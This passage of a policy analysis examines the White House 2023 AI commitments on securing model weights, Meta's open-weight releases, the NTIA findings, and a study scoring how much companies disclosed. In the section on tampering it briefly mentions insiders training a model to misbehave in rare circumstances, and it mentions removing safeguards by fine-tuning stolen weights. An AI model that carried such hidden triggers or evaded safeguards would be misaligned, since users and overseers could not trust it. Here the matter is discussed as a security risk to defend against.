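That phrase supports half of the sentence. If a company should prevent releases it has not approved, then weights should get out only when the company intends it. But nothing in the clause corresponds to the other half, "when security risks are considered". That half would matter to Meta because it is the only passage in either document that puts a condition on a company's deliberate decision to publish weights.

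The White House also left the scope rule out of the fact sheet. There, the companies promise security testing of "their AI systems before their release", without limiting this to models beyond the frontier. Someone who read only the fact sheet would reasonably have drawn two conclusions that the full text does not support: that the pledge covered the next Llama however strong it was, and that Meta had accepted a condition on publishing it.

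In September, the White House repeated the sentence word for word in the fact sheet for the eight new companies and again left it out of the commitments. This makes it less likely that the difference in July was a slip in a hurried press summary. The companies may have been willing to agree with the sentence but not to promise it. Its wording, "The companies agree that it is vital", is weaker than "the companies commit", which opens every other security promise in the fact sheet.

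Even if the sentence counted as a promise, it would be easy to keep. Any deliberate release is "intended", and a company can have "considered" the risks whatever it then decides. Meta could list the dangers of a model, conclude that the benefits were greater and publish the weights the same day. The sentence also does not specify whether a company must consider the risks to its own systems or the risks to everyone else, and only the second has much to do with publishing weights.

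### Promises that do apply to a release

The weight security clause stops applying once a model's weights are published, so two other commitments matter more at that point. The companies promised to red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope" and to publish reports on all significant releases. The text does not distinguish between releasing a model as a service and releasing its weights, so both promises apply to an open-weight model if it is in scope.

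They are also more specific. In red-teaming, a company must draw on independent experts and pay significant attention to whether the model could copy itself, control physical systems, or help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. Its report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's serious limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment.

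Neither promise sets a test result that a model must achieve before release. A company could find that its model gave real help to a weapons maker, report the finding, publish the weights and still have kept both promises. The embarrassment of publishing bad test results might well deter it from releasing the model. But the text allows a company to leave out results on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose, and these are the results most likely to embarrass it.

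Meta had done much of this for Llama 2 without being obliged to. In its later submission to the British government, Meta (2023) reported that it had tested whether the model could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that it had mitigated the findings, which it described as "marginal". It also pointed to an event at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2023, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies, including Llama 2. The weights had been public for several weeks by then, so Meta could not use the results to correct copies that people had already downloaded.

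### How Meta read the promise

Four days after the signing, the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Meta how its promise to protect model weights fitted with its support for open-source AI. A spokesperson repeated the company's safety argument for openness and added that openness spreads the benefits of AI. The spokesperson also described the testing of Llama 2, in which Meta's experts and some outside partners had looked for the prompts most likely to lead to crime, hateful content or unqualified advice.

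In Kahn's account, the spokesperson did not give the simplest answer, that the promise excluded Llama 2, although Kahn had explained this exclusion earlier in the same column. Perhaps Meta preferred to defend open release on its merits rather than point out, in the week of the ceremony, how little it had promised. Kahn concluded that Meta would probably defend publishing future models by saying it had "considered the security risks". He objected that considering the risks would not make a published model safe, since users could still remove its safeguards.

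Kahn based both his question and his prediction on the sentence in the fact sheet, which he quoted as part of the commitments. Meta gave a more precise reading in October. Before hosting the AI Safety Summit that autumn, the British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for them to address, one of which is security controls, including those for weights. The document links to answers from the seven companies that had signed in July.

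In its answer, Meta committed to treating unreleased weights of "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments" as core intellectual property. It restated the other duties almost word for word, but changed "unsanctioned release" to "unapproved release", which makes explicit that Meta decides whether a release is approved. This part of the submission omits the fact sheet's sentence about considering security risks.

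Meta also described its work on other models, which ranged from "purely open source research on public data" to proprietary models in consumer products, and said that it matched security to the sensitivity of each project. It limited its promise to frontier models and kept protections for the others as a matter of its own policy.

Although Meta argued strongly for openness, it wrote in a separate passage that not every model is suitable for an open-source licence, which means it expected to withhold some models. It did not explain how it would decide which ones, or connect this judgement to the White House pledge.

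### Compatible with open release, empty, or a procedure

The clause is easiest to read as compatible with open release. It aims only to prevent unsanctioned release, and the phrase "unreleased model weights" implies that companies release some weights. Even the fact sheet, which is less favourable to Meta, assumes that companies will sometimes publish weights on purpose. Under the same administration, NTIA later recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting some future ones, which would have been odd if the leading developers had already promised not to publish.

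A company can treat a model as core intellectual property even if it plans to give it away. Meta, for example, kept ownership of Llama 2 while distributing it for free under a licence. Meta also has ordinary commercial reasons to keep a model secret until launch, even if it intends to publish the model that day.

A more sceptical view is that the clause had no practical effect on Meta. It covered no model that Meta had on the market when it signed, and if the frontier moves as models improve, it may not have covered any of the Llama models in the table above. Meta could also end the duty whenever it liked. The company told the British government that the commitments reflected "things that we have been building into our products for years", which suggests it did not expect to change much.

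The clause would still bind Meta if it trained a model that led the field, until it published the weights, if it ever did. It would also make it hard for Meta to share such a model as loosely as it shared the first LLaMA. A company that intends to publish its weights is promising to protect them for a few months, and only if the model is advanced enough for the pledge to cover it.

The pledge can also be read as requiring a procedure before release. The promises on red-teaming and public reporting support this reading much better than the fact sheet's sentence, which is outside the commitments and which a company could satisfy with a memo. Together, these promises require a company to test an in-scope model with outside experts for particular dangers and to publish a report of what it found, whether it offers the model as a service or posts the weights. An outsider could check at least some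 of this. If Meta published an in-scope model without a report, or without testing it for help with biological weapons, it would have broken its word.

The procedural reading is therefore the only one under which the July promises could have affected how Meta released a model, though not whether it did. Any effect also depends on the scope rule. If the frontier stayed at its July 2023 level, Meta had to take these steps for Llama 3.1 405B. If the frontier moved, Meta could publish the model with whatever testing it chose, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out a month earlier and was slightly better.

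## Why guard weights that will later be published

In March 2024, Meta addressed the question of why a company should pay to protect weights that it plans to let anyone download. Answering NTIA's public request for advice on open models, Meta wrote that access controls and the detection of intruders and insiders keep weights from getting out "before a planned/controlled release" and also protect the models it will not publish.

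### Time to decide against publishing

A company can still decide not to publish a model while testing it, but it loses that choice if the weights leak. Meta told NTIA that it knew of no technical way to regain control of weights that had spread, or at least none that would work against a determined and well-funded opponent. METR (2025) found that developers' safety policies promise stronger security for models that approach dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. But a company learns what a model can do by testing it, so it has to guard the weights before it knows how dangerous they are.

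This time is useful only if the company sometimes decides not to publish, as Meta has. It released a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, a model that generates speech, but gave the model only to a small group of researchers because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. It also withheld a model that decodes images from brain activity. Meta told NTIA that not every model should be open, and that a company might give a highly advanced one to researchers first so that they could look for risks, which is the stage at which the original LLaMA leaked.

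Meta also changed how it described its White House promise, which has no end date. In October 2023, it told the British government that it would limit access to its unreleased frontier weights, again with no end date. In its later answer to NTIA, it promised to limit internal access "until we have completed our pre-release assessment efforts". That wording fits the aim of buying time to decide whether to publish, but it works badly if Meta decides not to. Read literally, it would let Meta finish testing a frontier model, conclude that it was too dangerous to publish, and then stop limiting which employees could reach the weights. Meta presumably did not intend this, and it separately promised to work with such weights in a secure environment.

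Once Meta publishes a model, the only part of this benefit that remains is what Meta learned from the tests, which can still help the model's users and the engineers who build the next one. Meta told NTIA that it had engaged outside specialists to help test future large models, mainly for chemical and biological risks.

### A copy that nobody has tampered with

An intruder might want to change the weights instead of copying them. A dishonest employee could in principle train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances that testers would be unlikely to try. If the model is closed, the company can replace the altered version on its own servers once it discovers the problem. The developer of an open model cannot patch the copies that people already have, as Meta acknowledged to NTIA.

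Protection against tampering therefore matters more to a company that publishes its weights than to one that does not, and it remains useful after release. A company can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that people can check that their copy matches the original. The fingerprint does not show whether the original was tampered with before release, which depends on the company's security.

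The weight security clause hardly covers this risk, because it is meant to prevent "unsanctioned release" and a saboteur can alter a model without releasing it. A programme for detecting insider threats would probably help against both release and sabotage, but a company could satisfy the clause by focusing on who can copy the weights and paying little attention to who can change them.

### Versions that stay private

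Training a model produces many sets of weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) distinguishes the base model's weights, those saved at intermediate points during training, and those of fine-tuned versions. A company that publishes one set may have good reasons to keep the others secret.

One reason is that a company might publish only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and keep the earlier version private. This has hardly applied to Meta, which published the base versions of Llama 2 alongside the chat versions. It would matter more to a company that had weakened a model's dangerous knowledge before publishing it. NTIA thought this method might work, though researchers did not yet know how well it compared with other safeguards. Such a company would have to protect the original indefinitely, since anyone who obtained it would have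 a model with that knowledge intact.

A company may also train a large model mainly to teach smaller ones, which learn to imitate its answers. The company may publish the small models, which are cheaper to run, and keep the teacher private. People who download a small model get some of the teacher's abilities but not its weights, so guarding those weights remains nearly as valuable. Guarding the weights also remains valuable for versions that a company adapts for its own products, which may have learned from private data. Meta noted that someone who analyses a model's weights might find sensitive information stored in them.

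### A commercial lead

Secrecy before release also keeps competitors from using a model before its owner does. Meta told NTIA that publishing weights might not make business sense at first, or at all, because of the cost of training. It cited estimates that within a few years the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion to train. A company can sell access to a model first and then publish the weights. In August 2026, Meta planned to do this with Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

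A company loses most of its lead on the day it publishes its weights. Meta's licence kept the very largest companies from using Llama 2 without permission, but smaller competitors could build on it at once. They could not easily repeat Meta's work, though, because Meta does not publish its training data with its models. NTIA notes that a company whose model becomes widely used can set the standards that others follow, and benefits from improvements that outside developers make for free. A company that publishes to gain these commercial advantages needs secrecy only until launch.

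### If spies will get the weights anyway

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that responded in part to the fear that open models give American technology to China. As Time reported, he argued that China is good at espionage and that "most tech companies are far from" secure enough to stop it from stealing advanced weights. He thought that if every company kept its models closed, "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries" would probably have access to the best ones, at the expense of start-ups and universities.

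Meta had made a milder version of this argument to NTIA in March. It wrote that closed models create "an illusion of security", and pointed to the arrest in California that month of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. It advised all developers, open and closed, to act as if their weights might reach bad actors.

Zuckerberg was at least partly right about security. RAND had concluded two months earlier that no company could yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. But that doesn't mean a company might as well publish its model. A state that wants to steal a model has to mount an operation that may fail, and if it succeeds, it has little reason to share the model. Publication gives the model to that state and to everyone who could never have stolen it. The espionage argument is therefore fairly strong when the worry is a rival government,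 but weak when it is a fraudster or a small terrorist group.

The argument suggests that the companies' 2023 promise on weight security was too weak to stop a serious state attacker. That could be a reason to publish, as Zuckerberg thought, but it could equally be a reason to improve security. A company that takes his advice still needs to protect its weights until release. If Chinese spies copied a Meta model during testing and Meta then found it too dangerous to publish, the spies would still have it.

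In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence, on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. They did not need to steal the weights, because Meta had published them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers evidently used the model anyway. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, points out that the model was far from the cutting edge and that it was unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Meta called the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant", given how much China was investing in AI and how quickly Chinese companies were releasing open models. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought the case showed the need for export controls on AI.

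### Release is permanent

Critics of open release give more weight to its permanence. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to open models, write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that "open release of model weights is irreversible". A company that is unsure how dangerous a model is can keep its options open by waiting, because it can publish the weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Users can also remove the safeguards in published weights, as Kahn objected when he criticised the pledge in 2023.

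Zuckerberg's essay repeated Meta's earlier argument that openness makes models safer. A critic quoted by Time answered that when the danger is catastrophic, an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. The critic compared this to a virus, which can kill within days while a treatment takes years to reach patients. This reply seems good for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. It is less convincing for spam or phishing, where defenders can fail sometimes and learn from their mistakes.

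Supporters of open release have two better answers. The first is that the safeguards on closed models fail too, and the company may never hear about it. Meta argued that bad actors who find a flaw in a closed model are unlikely to report it, whereas outside developers had reported dozens of bugs and possible improvements in Llama 2, which led to changes in the next generation of models. The second is that permanence has benefits. Kapoor and colleagues observe that companies regularly retire closed models, so scientists can no longer repeat earlier experiments on them. A researcher who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the company's plans change.

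These answers concern whether to publish weights, and they do not weaken the case for protecting them beforehand. A leak is as permanent as a planned release, but it happens before the company has finished testing and without the documentation that legitimate users need. Meta told NTIA that weights without code and instructions are not particularly useful to an ordinary developer.

### Marginal risk

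Much of the debate since 2024 has been about what to compare an open model with. Kapoor and colleagues argue for assessing an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already make possible. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if an encyclopaedia explains it equally well.

They propose assessing each kind of misuse in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, and describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong,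 only insufficient on their own to show an increased risk.

In one worked example, automated search for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had tools for it, defenders could use AI for it too, and a closed provider would struggle to tell a legitimate search from a malicious one. In the other, fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Open image models had made such images much easier to produce, people had already suffered harm, and the models could run on an ordinary laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible.

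The result for software flaws depended on the assumption, which the researchers stated, that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The assumption looks less safe now. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in 2026, which suggests that at least one leading developer was no longer willing to rely on it.

The paper has 25 authors, including Joelle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta. A month after it appeared, Meta cited it to NTIA and used phishing as an example of a low marginal risk. Meta argued that criminals can write deceptive emails without AI, and that the harm comes only when someone acts on one. NTIA was more concerned, and thought that phishing and similar deception might be the most significant way open models would help hackers in the near term. Meta and NTIA agreed on the method but reached different answers, partly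 because the evidence was thin.

Marginal risk is also a poor guide for the models that the White House pledge covers. Under the July 2023 text, these models are more advanced than any released so far, so the usual reason to expect a low marginal risk doesn't apply. The marginal-risk argument works much better for a company that publishes models slightly behind the leaders, as Meta did with the Llama models. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their framework can settle such decisions. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

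### What NTIA concluded

NTIA received 332 comments on its request. In its 48-page comment, Meta asked the government to keep restrictions on open models to a minimum. The most severe risk Meta identified was that the United States might restrict open models while other countries continued to invest in them. It compared such a policy with the old export controls on encryption, many of which the government later abandoned. It also argued that mandatory safety tests would be premature and asked officials to keep building on the White House commitments.

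In July 2024, NTIA reported that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and keep the ability to restrict some classes of weights later. This gave Meta most of what it wanted for the time being. Alan Davidson, who headed the agency, told the Associated Press that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the new report was more balanced. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, described the report as the White House coming out in favour of open models, which slightly overstates the agency's position.

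NTIA also adopted a strict version of marginal risk as its measure. It counted a risk only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology and from smaller AI models, and greater than what already published weights allowed. Under the last condition, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could greatly increase the danger even if no single release added much. NTIA seems to have seen this problem, since it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

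Most research on what models can do uses models that companies have already released. NTIA noted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the dangerous model was out, and that a restriction works best on weights that are not yet widely available. It suggested watching the leading closed models for early warnings, because open models would probably match them within months or years. All of this depends on companies keeping their unreleased weights private in the meantime, because a leak would remove both the company's option to withhold the weights and the government's option to restrict them.

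### After the Chinese open-weight models

NTIA wrote its report when many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. It worried that China and other rivals would use American weights to save money, improve their own models and get around American limits on the sale of advanced chips. It also recognised that if other countries able to build such models published them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

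Strong Chinese open-weight models are now available, and the White House commitments do not affect their supply because none of the sixteen companies that signed is Chinese. An American company that publishes a model no better than these gives Chinese engineers little that they lack and criminals little that they could not download elsewhere. The main remaining reasons to keep such a model's weights secret before release are to prevent tampering and to protect a commercial advantage.

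If a model is clearly ahead of the Chinese ones, its weights contain abilities that are not yet available to download, so theft or a leak would do more harm, and publication might too. By August 2026, Fortune reported, Zuckerberg was arguing against restrictions on foreign open models and for making American ones the best in the world. If Meta built such a model, it could no longer defend publication by arguing that the model added little to what was already available. It would have to show that the benefits of publishing outweighed a real additional risk, or that defenders would gain more from the model than attackers. Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to open a model, according to Fortune (2025).

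## What signatories have disclosed about protecting their weights

No inspector checks how companies guard their unreleased weights, so outsiders can judge only from what the companies publish. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues compared the signatories' public documents with the eight commitments and found that, by the end of 2024, most of the sixteen signatories had published nothing to show how they protected weights in particular. Meta was among the companies that scored zero on weight security, but that score is easy to misread because the researchers graded Meta on a model whose weights anyone could already download.

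### How the researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and quoted the White House's wording in each. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The scores cover 16 companies and reflect what they had made public by 31 December 2024.

Three of the indicators concern weight security:

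- The company has security controls that specifically protect model weights. General good practice in cybersecurity does not count.
- The company runs an insider threat detection programme that covers its models or AI services.
- The company limits access to weights to people who need it for their jobs. Limits on access to data or code do not count.

These match three of the clause's four duties. The researchers did not score the duty to treat weights as core intellectual property, which would have been hard to observe from outside.

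To find evidence, they first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the pages it found. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, arguing that this was fairer because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

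Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent). The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper describes the scorers' agreement as substantial, which is a little generous. About half of the final scores were 1s, and two people assigning 1s and 0s at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and the varying detail of the companies' documents.

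### The results

OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. The average was 53.3 per cent. Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators (66.7 per cent) and tied with Amazon for fifth place. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety that Meta joined in May 2024.

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Only six companies scored any points for it in the paper, and one of them, Palantir, got its points by default.

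| Company | Controls that protect weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited by job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33.3% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33.3% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| Meta and nine others | No | No | No | 0% |

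Anthropic was the only company with a documented insider programme, mentioned in its safety policy. It also described controls that require two people to act together, which it said were meant to protect weights. It missed the third point because it discussed access management tools in the policy without applying them specifically to weights. OpenAI described secure research environments and AccessManager, an internal service that controls which staff can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Amazon explained how it secures weights on its cloud service. Google earned a point for limiting access to staff who need it, but the researchers found nothing on how it secured the weights of its Gemini models during training.

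Among the companies that scored zero, IBM and Nvidia sell security products and Salesforce sells insider threat detection, but none of the three had clearly disclosed using these on its own models. Apple had published a good deal about Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing users' AI requests on its own servers, but the researchers gave it no credit for this because the system does not address the security of the weights.

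The difference between disclosures that scored 1 and those that scored 0 was sometimes small. Cohere had stated that only authorised employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools". The researchers gave it a 0, reasoning that infrastructure is not the same as weights. But they gave Microsoft a point for controlling access to its "AI technology", and their explanation of Google's point does not mention weights either. Cohere's security on this measure may be no worse than Microsoft's or Google's.

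### Why Meta scored zero

Wang and colleagues cite Meta's October 2023 submission to the British government for all three of Meta's zeros. They found that Meta had not specifically indicated that it used security practices for the weights of its Llama models. On insider threats, Meta had said it intended to have a detection programme but gave no evidence that it had set one up. The explanation for the third zero, on limiting access, repeats the insider-threat sentence word for word, presumably by mistake. A correct explanation would probably have been similar, because Meta had promised to limit access without describing how it did so.

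Microsoft also wrote to the British government that month, in response to the same request, and received both of its points for that document. The researchers read Microsoft's text as describing controls it already had and Meta's as listing things it meant to do. The distinction is fair, but it means that a difference of 66.7 percentage points between the two companies depended on how each had described itself in one document, fourteen months before the cut-off date.

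Meta had another opportunity to disclose its protections in March 2024, when it told NTIA why a company should protect weights before release. The researchers do not cite this comment for the weight security scores. It probably would not have raised Meta's score much, because there too Meta mostly made promises and gave reasons for them.

### The two averages

The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. Wang and colleagues kept both figures in the version published in conference proceedings. Palantir, a data analysis software company, accounts for the whole difference.

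The detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The sixteen companies then have 11 of 48 possible points across the three indicators, or 22.9 per cent. In the main text, however, Palantir is among eleven companies with a score of zero, and no company got full marks. Without Palantir's three points, the total is 8 of 48, or 16.7 per cent, which rounds to 17.

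Palantir's overall score has the same problem. The text gives it as 36.7 per cent, or 11 points out of 30, and the score table as 47 per cent, or 14 points. The researchers seem to have decided on the default at some stage and not applied it throughout the paper.

The correct average of the scores in the table is 22.9 per cent, with ten companies scoring zero, not eleven. But 17 per cent is a better measure of what companies have disclosed, because Palantir had disclosed nothing about protecting weights. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 points out of 45, or 17.8 per cent, which barely changes the conclusion.

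It is less clear why only Palantir got the default. The researchers gave Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and evaluations to other AI companies, three zeros based on Donovan, its platform for military and intelligence planning. If they had treated Scale AI like Palantir, the average would have been 29.2 per cent. They acknowledge in their recommendations that a promise to protect weights makes little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

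### Scoring a company on weights it has given away

The commitment on watermarking had the highest average, 92.2 per cent, also largely because of default scores. Eight of the 16 signatories had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks because they treated inapplicable commitments as met.

The researchers did not extend this principle to companies that publish their weights. They graded weight security on each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. Meta's was Llama 3.3, whose weights it had published that December, so the clause did not cover them by the cut-off date, but Meta still scored zero. IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI also scored zero on flagships whose weights they had published.

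This is inconsistent. With the default that Anthropic received for watermarking, Meta would have scored 23 out of 30, or 76.7 per cent, level with Google and ahead of Microsoft. But that result would also have been strange, since Meta would have earned full marks for protecting weights while publishing them. It would also have been wrong, because Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and so presumably already held important unreleased weights at the end of 2024, which the clause would have covered if they were in scope.

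"Not applicable" would have been a better score for Llama 3.3 on the three indicators, leaving Meta with 20 out of 27, or 74.1 per cent. The researchers could then have asked separately how Meta protects the models it has not yet released. A company's flagship model is a sensible choice for checking whether the company reports a model's limitations, but not for checking how well it protects weights, unless the flagship's weights are secret.

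Seven of the signatories that develop models kept their flagship's weights private: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Inflection and OpenAI. Although the clause fits these companies much better, together they earned only 6 of a possible 21 points, or 29 per cent. So publishing weights explains some of the zeros, but disclosure was poor even among companies whose business depends on keeping weights private. Microsoft fits neither group because the researchers took the open-weight Phi-4 as its flagship, but gave the company points for company-wide controls it had described before Phi-4 existed.

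The scores on red-teaming and public reporting are more informative about Llama 3.3, because those promises concern what a company does when it releases a model. Meta met two of the three red-teaming indicators. It missed the third because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves, or what happens when they interact with other systems and use tools, both of which the White House text lists.

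On public reporting, Meta met five of seven indicators, the same number as OpenAI. The model card for Llama 3.3, a short document that accompanies the model, covered its capabilities, limitations, intended and prohibited uses, and safety tests for hacking, child safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It did not cover fairness and bias, and it described Meta's test attacks on the model without giving the results. This last gap matters most for an open-weight model, because the results would be the best public evidence of what Meta knew when it decided to publish the weights, which it could not reverse.

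Meta also argued that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations fulfilled its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information that goes beyond what is public. Meta still earned three of the four points for information sharing, mainly through its membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that they found evidence it had broken one. They acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything. A company could run an excellent insider-threat programme, never mention it and score zero.

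The method could not have detected a breach, because evidence of one would most likely come from a leak, a former employee, a court case or a journalist, and the researchers excluded leaked information and press reports. Unconfirmed reports that Llama 3.1 405B leaked the day before its release therefore could not affect Meta's score. The researchers also gave a company credit for a good step even when its other conduct worked against that step. Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

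The scores can overstate or understate a company's security. A point shows that a company has described a practice in public, and nobody outside has checked whether the practice works. Most of the evidence for the weight security points comes from the companies themselves. Google, which has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry, scored half as much as Anthropic, which was then three years old. It seems unlikely that this difference reflects how hard it would have been to steal each company's weights.

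Secrecy can also be part of good security, since a thief would benefit from knowing how much data a server can send before it triggers an alarm, or which employees can copy a file. But a company can disclose that a programme exists without disclosing how it is set up. The researchers point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, apparently without harm. If a company named the level it had reached on RAND's scale, the public would learn considerably more than most signatories have disclosed, and an intelligence service would learn little that it could not work out for itself.

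The researchers also suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a promise, describing what they had done to meet each part of it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. A regulator or auditor could also inspect the security measures in confidence and publish only a verdict. Without such reports or verdicts, companies that stay silent can get the same score whether their security is strong or weak.

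Asking the companies directly has not produced much more. In July 2024, a year after the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had addressed each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and investment in safety research, but less progress on information sharing and public reporting. She relied on the companies' brief replies and comments from outside experts. Companies' own progress updates have been similarly thin. Wang and colleagues quote one claim to be "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which came with no supporting proof.

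### Meta's account in 2026

Meta said more about its security in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, the model that runs its Meta AI assistant, without publishing its weights. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced that it would publish safety reports on such models, covering its risk assessments, test results, reasons for deployment and remaining limitations. The announcement does not mention weight security, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, has a short section on it.

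Meta has described five measures for protecting its weights. It keeps a central inventory of where the weights are and how sensitive they are, from a model's inception until after its release, and looks for unregistered copies. It scores the sensitivity of each saved version of a model and applies stricter controls to those with higher scores. It limits who can read or change the weights. A central team continuously watches for unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and can investigate and contain an incident. Meta also studies likely attackers and uses what it learns to improve its defences.

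This is an advance on the 2023 submission because Meta now describes these measures as existing practice. The White House clause does not mention an inventory, but one is a sensible addition because a company needs to know where its copies are to protect them. The controls on changing weights also address tampering.

Under the 2024 study's criteria, Meta would now very probably earn the point for controls that protect weights. It might earn the one for limiting access, although it does not say that access depends on a person's job. It would probably still not earn the one for insider threats. Its monitoring for theft would catch some dishonest employees, but it does not mention the programme for its own staff that it promised in 2023. Meta would therefore score one or two points out of three, and two would equal the study's best genuine score.

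Meta does not identify the attackers that its defences should stop, whereas Anthropic's policy lists them. Meta also does not say how many people have access to its weights, name an outside security standard or report an independent test of its defences. It mentions sensitivity scores but does not explain how it calculates them or which controls a high score triggers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Meta's security is closer to RAND's SL2 or SL4.

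According to the report, Meta's testing could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so Meta classed the unprotected model as "high risk". It then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because of its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse malicious requests, detecting users who persist in them, and monitoring behaviour over long periods. The last two work only while Meta runs the model on its own systems, and someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

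Meta did not assess malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". That is reasonable for a model that people can use only through Meta's own products, but it makes the lower rating depend on the weights staying private. Meta also has a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, without alignment training, which it uses to measure what the model can do. Someone who stole that version would not need to fine-tune it. Meta describes the security measures that support the whole assessment in about half a page of a report of more than 150 pages.

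Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July and offered it to outside developers through an API. The new model was much better at hacking, solving 92.9 per cent of the Cybench security exercises on the first attempt, up from 65.4 per cent for the original. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the company could no longer rule out a "high risk" rating for cybersecurity before safeguards, in addition to the one for chemical and biological weapons. Its section on protecting the weights is two sentences long and refers readers to the measures in the April report. If Meta's sensitivity scores take a model's capabilities into account, the stronger model should have received stricter controls, but Meta did not report whether it had.

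## Meta's own rules for releasing weights

The White House commitments contain no test for when a company may publish a model's weights. Meta wrote one in February 2025 in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which followed another voluntary pledge it signed in May 2024. Meta replaced that text in April 2026 and has since renamed the policy again. In the first two versions, Meta rates each of its most advanced models by how much the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The rating determines how closely Meta must guard the weights and whether it may release them.

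### The Frontier AI Framework, February 2025

Meta (2025) worked backwards from six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, three involving hacking or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, and another is the spread of known weapons to people with little or moderate skill. To make the list, an outcome had to be plausible, devastating and impossible to bring about with existing tools. Its effects also had to be immediate or beyond repair, which excluded harms that build up slowly.

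For each outcome, Meta described one or two threat scenarios. A threat scenario is a step in the attack that the attacker cannot skip, such as a small, unskilled group completing complex laboratory work. Meta reasoned that if a model does not make that step possible, nobody can use the model to cause the outcome. The reasoning fails if attackers can avoid the step in a way Meta has not thought of.

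Meta tests its models for the abilities that each scenario requires, such as explaining technical biology to a layperson. It continues training a model that lacks them and looks more closely at one that has them, sometimes with an uplift study. In such a study, some people attempt a task with the model, while a control group has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The ratings had no numerical cut-offs, because Meta thought the science of testing was not mature enough for them. Experts weighed the evidence and senior managers approved the result.

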